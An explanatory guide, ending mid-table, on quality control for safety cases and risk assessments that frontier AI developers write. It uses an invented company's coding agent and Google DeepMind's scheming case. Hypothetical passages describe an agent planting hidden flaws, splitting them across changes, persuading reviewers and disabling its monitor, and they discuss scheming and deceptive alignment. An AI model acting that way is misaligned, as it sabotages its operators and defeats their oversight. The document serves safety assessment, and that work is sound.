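# Quality control for safety cases and risk assessments that AI developers write themselves

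## Who writes these documents, who reads them, and why authorship matters

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also write the safety cases and risk assessments they use to argue that those models are safe enough to train further, use internally or release. Managers, regulators, customers and outside researchers must then judge the risk largely from the developer's account. Quality control means checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion, finding what the developer left out, and getting the faults corrected.

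| Document | What the developer puts in it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Its published policy on which risks it tests for, which results trigger safeguards and who decides | All its frontier models |
| Dangerous-capability assessment | Tests of whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, with a judgement on what the results show | One model |
| Risk report | Its own written assessment of the risks its models pose, with its reasons and evidence | One model or several |
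| Safety case | A structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting | One system in one setting |
| Model card or system card | A public description of a model, usually with summaries of tests and safeguards | One model or product |

A safety case requires the most from its author. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an argument about an outcome, so test results or a list of good practices are not enough. The developer has to start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and argue that it is safe. Few public documents meet this standard. Google DeepMind's case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is incapable of harmful scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, comes close. Six outside reviewers examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming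 Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) and found its argument unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model.

### How claim, argument and evidence fit together

Take an invented company, Larch, which has built a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software on its own. Larch wants its engineers to use the agent on the company's products. The worry is that the agent might slip a hidden flaw into the code. Larch's safety case has this top claim: the agent is safe enough for our engineers to use, because fewer than one in twenty flaws it might plant would reach a live product. A claim is a statement, true or false, that needs support from evidence or from lower claims. Larch offers two lower claims:

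- Every change the agent makes passes through a review by a monitoring program and a human engineer. The evidence is the permission settings, which give the agent no other route to live code.
- That review catches nearly all planted flaws. The evidence is a test in which Larch told the agent to hide a flaw in each of 200 changes, and the review caught 197.

The argument connects the evidence to the main claim. If everything that reaches a product goes through the review, and the review misses 3 flaws in 200 (1.5%), then fewer than one in twenty flaws should get through.

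A doubtful reader can now point to the specific part of the argument they doubt. Larch may have asked for hidden flaws with one plain prompt, and the agent might have hidden them better with practice. That is a doubt about elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance on a test through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. The agent might also be able to split a flaw across two changes that each look harmless. And Larch has given no reason why one in twenty is low enough. Each of these is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim.

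Even if Larch answers them all, three flaws still got through, and someone at Larch must knowingly accept the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. The case also needs validity conditions, which state the model versions, uses, dates and events for which it holds. If those conditions are no longer met, Larch must redo the case. A new version of the agent would invalidate this case, as would a decision to drop the human engineer from the review.

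Larch's case supports a decision about use by staff. Developers make similar decisions about whether to keep training a model and whether to release it. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-makers, who may be senior managers, the board or a regulator. It helps if the document names the decision. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its scheming case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had only meant it as research.

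### What the law requires in late 2026

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. A system card can serve as the report. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule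 it specifies. The public does not see these summaries. A California State Assembly analysis lists that confidentiality among the changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same plan. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a little stricter in places. The developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk-management topic, and the state office must agree to any departure from the three-month schedule. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

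Both acts prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Neither requires a safety case. As of July 2026, neither required an independent audit, unlike the newer Illinois act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California has since adopted separate laws with what the governor's office describes as the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI technology (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026). The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*).

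The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice that has a chapter on safety and security. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act as adopted in 2024 allowed the European Commission to fine these providers from August 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the chapter. OpenAI records its assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report and considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It also commits to documenting why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. This documentation is closer to a safety case than anything the California or New York act requires.

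### Four ways self-authorship can lower quality

The people who write a safety case work for the developer, which earns money from a model once customers can use it. If they find the risk unacceptable, the developer has to delay the release, add safeguards or withhold the model. The developer's interests can also weaken the case over time. Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks either the stealth or the situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) needed for harmful scheming. But situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, as Barrett and colleagues point out, so the developer is working to build capabilities that could invalidate its argument.

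Even honest authors are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what they already believe. An official inquiry found that it influenced the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, because the assessors had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists reasoning flaws that reviewers commonly find. Authors treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence, dismiss results that contradict them, argue in circles from untested assumptions, and overestimate how hard an attack would be.

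One premise of Google DeepMind's safety case looks like an example of author bias. The premise is that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples and found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The outage shows that a single accepted change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage, although it was an accident and so does not prove that sabotage would go unnoticed. Outsiders cannot tell whether bias kept such cases out of the original document, but a team trying to break the premise would probably have found them.

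The author decides which risks, which system and which uses the document covers, and can leave any of these vague. Google DeepMind's safety case applies to "internal deployment", but the reviewers, Barrett and colleagues, could not establish whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. They also could not tell whether the system was the model alone or the model with its tools and memory. The top claim rules out "severe harm" without defining it, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. When terms are this vague, a reviewer and an author can disagree about a claim simply because they interpret it differently.

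Developers control which evidence readers see. A developer can run twenty tests and describe twelve, or publish its argument without the supporting analysis. Google DeepMind did not publish any analyses of hazards and safety requirements it may have done for its safety case, so reviewers had to work without them. State laws leave developers much of this control. California and New York require summaries of assessments, but both let the developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The California act, in AGORA's text, offers some protection against abuse by requiring the developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. However, a developer can leave out a test without redacting anything, and readers then see no sign of the omission.

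### Why the developer should remain the author

The main objection to having someone else write the document is practical. Buhl and colleagues observe that developers know more about their systems than any regulator, and know it earlier, and that some of this knowledge is tacit and would be hard to hand over even if the law required it. The outside review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months, even though the reviewers started from a finished argument. An outsider building the argument from nothing would need far longer, and the model would keep changing in the meantime.

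The other reason for developers to write their own safety cases is responsibility. Safety cases spread through industries such as petrochemicals and transport after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly followed design rules, and critics said these gave them little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. A company that has to make the argument itself cannot defend itself after an accident by saying it followed the rules. It also has a chance to find flaws while it can still change the design. If a regulator or hired consultant wrote the case, the developer would have to defend someone else's reasoning about its own product.

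Legislators have accepted much of this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government the power to verify their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

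Buhl and colleagues concede that under this arrangement regulators may come to depend on the industry for expertise, because they never have to work out for themselves what good practice looks like. They also report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe that they do. Some critics think safety cases give false assurance. These are reasons to put effort into verifying developers' safety cases, because trust alone does nothing about the four effects above.

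### Kinds of checking

People use words like audit, evaluation and third-party assessment for quite different jobs. Of these jobs, internal review is the closest to the author. Buhl and colleagues want separate parts of the company to write, review and stress-test the safety case. Internal reviewers can see almost everything the authors saw, but they share their employer's stake in the conclusion. A company can counter this by assigning someone to disagree, as OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines do. The result may be a dissent report, in which someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and gives a separate view of the risk.

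An external reviewer is a person or organization outside the developer that judges its document. The Frontier Model Forum sorts outsiders' work into three functions: confirmation of the developer's work, robustness (testing the same safety claims by other methods) and supplementation of the developer's staff.

| Function | Form | What the outsider does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Replication | Runs the developer's key tests again, often those with surprising or near-threshold results | Needs a near-identical model and full documentation |
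| Confirmation | Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure what the developer says they measure | Misses errors that appear only when the tests run |
| Confirmation | Holistic review | Traces the reasoning from evidence to conclusion | Sees the design on paper, at one moment |
| Robustness | Open-ended assessment | Tests the model with methods of the outsider's own choosing | Few people have both the testing skill and the subject knowledge |
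| Robustness | Adversarial testing | Tries to break the safeguards as an attacker would | Depends on the testers' skill and imagination |
| Supplementation | Extra expertise or capacity | Designs or runs tests for the developer's own use | Does not examine the developer's claims |

At Larch, a reviewer doing confirmation might repeat the 200-flaw test, or ask whether flaws planted on request resemble the ones an agent would choose for itself. Confirmation also includes reviewing the developer's reasoning, through methodology review or holistic review. The most extensive form of this is to build a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. An assessor testing for robustness would instead attack the review process in a different way from Larch's test. If the result agreed with Larch's, it would be stronger evidence than a repeat of the same test,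 because a repeat can miss whatever the original missed.

In a published document, supplementation can look like a check. A biosecurity expert who designs a test for a developer is helping to produce the developer's evidence, and somebody else still has to review the result. California and New York both require large developers to summarise how far third-party evaluators took part, but a line in a system card about outside experts could refer to any of the three functions, so a reader should find out which. It also matters who set the terms, because developers choose when to bring assessors in and how deep they go, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and this gives the developer, as author, back some control over scope.

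The typology leaves out assessments of regulatory compliance. Checking compliance with a safety framework is a separate task, which covers whether the developer ran the tests it promised, applied the safeguards and got the right people to sign off. New York's act will let the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. But the check is easiest to pass for a company that promised little. Buhl and colleagues therefore hold that a safety case must also justify the framework and explain why a model that stays below the developer's thresholds is safe enough to deploy.

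## Writing a safety case that an outsider can check

An outside reviewer can test a safety case only if the author has written down what it covers and how its parts connect. The table lists ten things the author should supply. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* advises reviewers to ask for most of them, after its reviewers had to work out several themselves.

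| What the author supplies | What a reviewer cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| The decision the case supports | Judge how strong the evidence has to be |
| A top claim with a defined harm and a threshold | Name a result that would prove the claim false |
| The system: model, tools, memory, monitors, people | Tell whether the developer tested the system it plans to use |
| The setting and the users | Estimate how far a failure could spread |
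| The hazard analysis | Tell whether the case deals with the right dangers |
| Each inference, with its justification | Find the step at which the argument fails |
| Known defeaters and their status | Separate the doubts the developer answered from those it missed |
| The residual risk and who accepts it | Ask that person why the risk is acceptable |
| Confidence | See which parts the developer itself finds weak |
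| Validity conditions | Tell whether the case still applies |

### Turning "safe for internal use" into a checkable claim

Suppose Larch, the invented company with the coding agent, had started with the top claim "the model is safe for internal use". Nobody could show that this claim is false, because even if the agent planted a flaw and customers lost money, Larch could reply that the loss was small, or that the agent's tools were at fault rather than the model.

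Larch starts its rewrite by stating that the head of engineering must decide whether 60 product engineers may use the agent on two live products from March 1 to May 31. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, advise developers to ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether they could recover from it. Larch can withdraw its agent within a day, but a company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot take it back, so it needs much stronger evidence.

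Next come the harm and the threshold. A developer could claim that its system poses no risk at all, but it would struggle to support that with much confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest a weaker form of claim, in which the probability of a harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. Larch writes:

> From March 1 to May 31, while 60 product engineers use version 2.1 of the agent as described here, any flaw the agent tries to plant has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching a live product and costing Larch and its customers more than $5 million.

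Larch also has to justify the number. Its board already accepts a 1-in-100 chance per quarter of a loss that size from human error. Ten attempts by the agent would add at most another 1 in 100. Larch will withdraw the agent the first time the review catches a planted flaw, so it expects far fewer than ten attempts.

The claim is about what happens if the agent tries, so Larch does not have to show that the agent never would. This makes it a control argument, which holds that the system may be able to do harm but controls prevent it. An inability argument, like Google DeepMind's, holds that the system could not do the harm.

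The words "as described here" refer to a description of the system and its setting. Larch lists the model version, the agent's tools (it can read code, run tests and propose changes), its memory, the monitoring program and the engineers who review changes. Writing this down exposes two differences between Larch's 200-flaw test and normal use. Larch ran the test with the agent's memory off, but the engineers want it on, and an agent with a memory might learn which flaws the monitor catches. Each engineer also reviewed ten changes a day during the test, but would review forty in normal use.

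Then Larch needs a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways in which the system could cause harm in its setting. Bloomfield and Rushby say this is among the hardest and most failure-prone parts of safety engineering. They report that accidents of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that did not deal properly with every hazard, and that none has come from a failure to verify that the aircraft's systems met those requirements. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

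Larch's engineers and security staff find five hazards. The agent could plant a flaw in one change, split a flaw across two changes, talk an engineer into approving a flawed change, tamper with the monitor, or copy customer data out of the company. The top claim does not cover copying data, so Larch must either address that hazard in a separate argument or state that the case leaves it out. Safeguards can also add hazards. If the monitor keeps copies of everything it reads, data could leak from those copies too.

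### Linking the evidence to the claim

Larch supports its top claim with three lower claims:

- The agent has no route to a live product except through reviewed changes.
- The review stops at least 19 in 20 of the flaws the agent might plant.
- Of the planted flaws that reach a live product, at most 1 in 50 cost more than $5 million.

If all three are true, the chance of a large loss from any one attempt is at most 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 1,000.

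*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) allows only five kinds of step in such arguments, and Larch uses all of them. Making "safe for internal use" precise is a concretion, splitting the result into three claims is a decomposition, and multiplying the fractions is a calculation. Going from the test records to the statement that the review caught 197 of 200 flaws is evidence incorporation. Replacing that statement with the one Larch needs, about flaws the agent might plant of its own accord, is a substitution.

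Under this method each step should be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be too. Where a step has a gap, the author closes it with a side-claim and has to support that too. Larch's substitution needs the side-claim that the agent is no better at hiding flaws when it chooses to than when Larch asks it to. Larch has no evidence for this, and the gap would have been easy to miss in ordinary prose.

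Good evidence must also distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend compares how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true with how likely it would be if *c* were false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and evidence that gives a value near zero is worthless. Suppose Larch would have a 90% chance of its test result if its review really stops 19 in 20 flaws. If the review is worse than that, the chance might still be 60%, because the agent may not have tried hard in the test. The measure is then 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. If Larch first trained a copy of the agent to hide flaws, a weak review might have only a 10% chance of doing so well, and the measure for the same test result would be 0.8. These inputs are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise making the comparison in words,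 but Larch can still use the measure to choose which test to run next.

### Recording doubts and accepting what remains

Larch keeps a log of defeaters as part of the case.

| Defeater | Status |
|---|---|
| The agent might hide flaws better with practice | Open. Larch will train a copy to hide flaws and repeat the test |
| The agent could split a flaw across two changes | Answered. The monitor now reads each change together with the previous month's, and passed a new test |
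| The test ran with memory off | Answered. Engineers will use the agent with memory off |
| Only 2 of the last 400 flaws in live products cost over $5 million, but those were accidents, and the agent could aim for the costliest code | Answered. The agent may not change payment code |
| An engineer might mistake a planted flaw for an honest error, so Larch would not withdraw the agent | Accepted as residual risk |

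The unresolved defeater in the first row is enough to stop Larch from using the case. Barrett and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that until a defeater is resolved, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it in the argument.

A one-line status gives a reviewer little information. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to list sixteen things to record about each defeater, including who found it and how, the version of the system it applies to, the limits of the fix, and what would reopen the question. It also recommends that authors record the doubts they rejected and their reasons, since a reviewer may well raise the same ones. So far Gohar and colleagues have demonstrated the cards in only two case studies and have not tested them with users.

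The last row needs the name of the person who accepts the remaining risk. In safety-critical industries, a designated risk owner decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). British practice is to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. At Larch, the head of engineering signs and records the date and the reason. AI developers have no shared standard for acceptable risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists consistent acceptance criteria among the unsolved questions. A reviewer therefore has only the written reason by which to judge the decision.

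### How doubt adds up, and when the case expires

Larch's case involves two probabilities, the 1 in 1,000 that describes how safe the system is and Larch's confidence that its argument for that figure is right.

Suppose Larch closes its open defeater and is 95% confident in each of the three lower claims, all of which it needs. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. They may well not be independent, because the same security team produced much of the evidence and could have made the same mistake throughout. Larch can still be at least 85% confident that all three are true, however they depend on one another, because each has a 5% chance of being false and the chance that at least one is false is therefore at most 15%. (Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions behind this minimum, but the minimum holds without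 it.) Confidence could be at most 95%, which would be the case if the three claims could only fail together.

This assumes that the step from the three claims to the top claim is certain. If Larch is only 95% sure of that step as well, the figure falls to about 81%, with a floor of 80%.

Real cases have many more parts. Barrett and colleagues worked through a seven-component fragment of a case about cyberattacks. The fragment argued that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. They chose moderate confidence levels for the components as an illustration. Multiplying these gave 20%, and the floor was zero. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, which they think would be extremely difficult to reach.

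The final number deserves little trust, partly because a thorough author who spells out more claims gets a lower figure than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a study of twelve methods for calculating confidence in such arguments, all of which could give implausible results. Another approach counts how many of the known defeaters the author has resolved, but *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this approach does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. The arithmetic is most useful for showing an author that being "fairly sure" of every claim is not good enough. Larch would help a reviewer more by naming its weakest claim, the second one, and explaining why it is weak.

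The validity conditions come last. Larch's case expires on May 31. It expires sooner if Larch changes the model version, gives the agent a new tool or switches on its memory, if engineers start reviewing more than ten changes a day, or if the review catches a planted flaw. Somebody at Larch can watch for each of these events. A promise to revisit the case "if capabilities change significantly" would leave Larch to decide, under pressure, whether a change was significant.

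### The complaint from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, think AI safety cases have copied the form of an established practice but left out much of its substance. AI researchers recommend safety cases because nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries use them, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a good reason only if AI safety cases also use those industries' methods.

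In those industries, the safety case reports on work that starts with the first design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers identify the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and document what is left. The York paper finds that AI safety cases are mostly written at the end, and argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found no dangerous behaviour. It contrasts this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and testing is one step among many. It also warns of "paper safety", where the document just confirms a decision the company has already made.

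Bloomfield and Rushby had made a similar complaint in 2024. None of the company and government frameworks they examined mentioned safety requirements for the whole system or separate guards for a component that nobody can fully trust. The frameworks relied on trying to make the model misbehave and then adjusting the model itself.

Feakins and colleagues sketch a case of their own to show what they want instead. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that goal they consider two hazardous events: the model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it is deceptively aligned, meaning it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, they make separate arguments about controls during development, at deployment and after deployment.

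They go through the weapons hazard in more detail. The training data contains dangerous information and is too large to filter completely, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds another safety-training method. Training on human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that.

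The sketch improves on a list of test results because it makes the developer account for its choices before the tests. But it would not pass the checks in the table above, because it concerns frontier AI in general rather than a particular model or setting, and its evidence comes from published research. It shows where a developer's evidence should go but does not show whether any developer could produce enough of it. The criticism is more convincing than the sketch, and it applies to Google DeepMind's case, which came without a published hazard analysis.

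### Making the decision-maker's understanding part of the case

Even a complete safety case may not help if the person who signs it does not understand it. Readers could once assume that a company with a good safety case had people who understood the system, because writing the case required that understanding. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think this assumption is no longer safe, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write a coherent safety case that no human has thought through.

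They propose two more documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, extends the safety case to justify why the available understanding is good enough for this decision. Among other things, it lists the argument's simplifications and explains why each is close enough to the truth. In the second, a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand four things well enough to decide: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to consider. The decision-maker should be able to reason through each one, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. One proposed test is whether the decision-maker can defend the case without help from an AI.

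Nobody can master every part of a large case, so the statement separates what the decision-maker understands directly from what they take on trust, and gives reasons for that trust. It also lists what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. Larch's head of engineering might not know how the monitor scores a change, which is fine as long as the monitor's test results are sound. But she should not sign if she does not know why Larch believes the agent would be no better at hiding flaws in real use than in the test.

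A team of four tried the method over twelve weeks by role-playing an invented robotics company, RobotCorp, that wanted to use a coding agent. They could not make a case for deploying the agent as first planned, so they changed the decision from whether to deploy it to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. The team devised the tests of understanding but never took them, and there is no evidence yet that the tests can distinguish an executive who understands a case from one who has rehearsed the answers.

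### Is AI too poorly understood for this?

AI developers can object that their field cannot deliver this aviation-style rigour. Aircraft engineers can aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours partly because they know how their software works, whereas nobody knows how a large neural network works. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, and say that testing such a system from the outside gives very low confidence. Feakins and colleagues concede that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work well for frontier AI.

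Aviation has run into the same difficulty. It grades software from level E, the least critical, to level A. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that engineers have shown machine learning can fit the normal approval process up to level C for some uses, such as recognising runway signs. It also cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level.

The reply is a good answer to demands for tiny failure rates or proof that a model will behave, but it does not excuse a developer from most of the items in the table. Larch did not need to understand its neural network to notice that it had tested the agent with its memory off, or that its engineers would be reviewing four times as many changes. The reply is also stronger for a model on general release, because its developer cannot know everything that customers will do with it. A company that uses its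 own model internally can find out who the users are and what the model can reach.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the model, the part that nobody understands, with simpler guards that engineers can verify. This works well when checking a result is easier than producing it. Larch's permission settings are such a guard, and they support its first claim well. Its second claim is harder to support, because a well-hidden flaw can be very difficult to find. If Larch cannot be confident enough in that claim, it can do what the RobotCorp team did and make a smaller decision, such as letting the agent write test code that never reaches a customer.

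## Reporting dangerous-capability tests so that others can check them

Larch's hazard analysis included the risk that its coding agent would tamper with the program that monitors it. Suppose Larch tests for this and writes in its safety case: "In 30 attempts, the agent never disabled the monitor." A reviewer cannot tell from that sentence whether the agent is able to disable the monitor. The agent may have refused the task or lacked a tool it normally has. The tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even if Larch ran a good test, 30 attempts may be too few to support its claim.

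A report that someone else could check might look like this:

| Item | Larch's entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | The agent switches off or alters the monitor, so engineers see a flawed change without a warning |
| Sample task | One task of typical difficulty, with the agent's full transcript: fix a bug, and stop the monitor from reading the change |
| Model version and safeguards | A copy of version 2.1 that Larch trained not to refuse such tasks, with memory off |
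| Elicitation | The agent's normal tools, one attempt at each of 30 tasks, up to two hours per attempt. Larch developed its prompts on 12 other tasks |
| Human baseline | Four of Larch's security engineers, with the same access and a day per task, succeeded at 11 of the 30 |
| Scoring | Success means that the monitor fails to read a change. A script checks the monitor's log, and a person reads every transcript |
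| Result and uncertainty | No successes in 30. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 9.5% |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | A single success. Larch sent this rule to an outside assessor before the test |

The human baseline shows that the tasks are possible. If the security engineers had also failed all 30, the agent's score of zero would be little evidence that it lacks dangerous capabilities.

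### The STREAM standard

Larch's table is a shortened version of the requirements in STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Much of it would also apply to tests in other fields, such as cybersecurity, and to trials of how much a model helps people with a task, though such trials need further reporting rules.

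The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of test runs. For the model version, a developer must at least say whether it tested the version it released. If it tested only other versions, full credit requires an estimate of how their capabilities differ from the released model's. The report itself must contain all of this information, so a developer that uses a published benchmark gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the original paper.

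Some criteria apply when another AI model grades the answers. The developer should name that model and report whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts, since model graders can favour answers from their own family of models. Under other criteria, the developer should state how long its safety team had to consider the results before release and whether there were notable disagreements about them.

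STREAM grades disclosure, so a developer can earn full credit for clearly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They also think that a report that falls short of full credit on any criterion gives outsiders too little information for independent scrutiny.

### How three model reports scored

No report has come close to that. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM, and were among the most detailed at the time. The companies' safety teams had a chance to dispute the scores before publication.

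Between them, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, by the authors' count. The best-documented test in each report met fewer of the applicable criteria, even counting those met in part: 11 of 20 for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4, and 5 of 19 for Gemini. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

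Some of these omissions could mislead a reader. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, exactly the same as its predecessor o1. It had used a version in which the model picks one answer from a list. The test's makers, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had probably hidden an improvement. (SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have cited it.)

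Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can report a series of small improvements without mentioning that its models have overtaken the experts. Anthropic's report covered 33 private questions on bioweapons knowledge but showed none of them, so readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning.

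Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed, so their scores may not describe current practice. No comparable scoring of 2026 model cards seems to exist. Comparing models is still difficult. In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom noted in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers who report the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings.

STREAM does not seem to have had a second version either, but newer guidance covers more kinds of test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. This guidance tells evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, and to name the company that hosted the model, because the same model can perform differently on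 different hosts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a general reporting framework, asks more directly than STREAM whether the developer ran the test on earlier versions of the model and left those results out.

### Fixing the decisive result in advance

None of the three reports included a statement of what test result would have changed its conclusion. Of everything missing from all three, this would probably be the most useful to a reviewer. Unless a developer specifies that result in advance, it can get an unexpectedly high score and then decide that the test was too easy to matter.

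McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. The test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert skill. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so the developer must test further. The developer in the example registers this interpretation of the scores with an outside body before running the test. It may revise the interpretation later but must disclose that it has done so.

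Developers can reply that they weigh all the evidence and that no single score determines the risk rating. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk. In 2025, Anthropic published a threshold for each test and OpenAI had internal ones, but neither company's report explained which combination of results would have raised the model's risk rating. The problem goes beyond biology. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

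A developer that wants to keep its thresholds secret can still prove that it set them in advance. It runs the document containing them through a program that produces a short code, called a hash, and publishes the hash. Anyone who is later shown the document can run the same program and check that the hashes match, because any change to the text would produce a different one. *Evaluation Cards* lists this among the ways to support transparency when full publication is impossible. If the document also lists every test the developer plans to run, a reviewer can see which ones are missing from the final report.

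### What a run of failures can show

Larch's 30 failures are compatible with an agent that succeeds fairly often. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 9.5% and smaller when *p* is higher, so 9.5% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would have about a 21% chance of failing all 30 attempts (0.95^30).

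In real use, an agent or an attacker can often try again. With a success rate of 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
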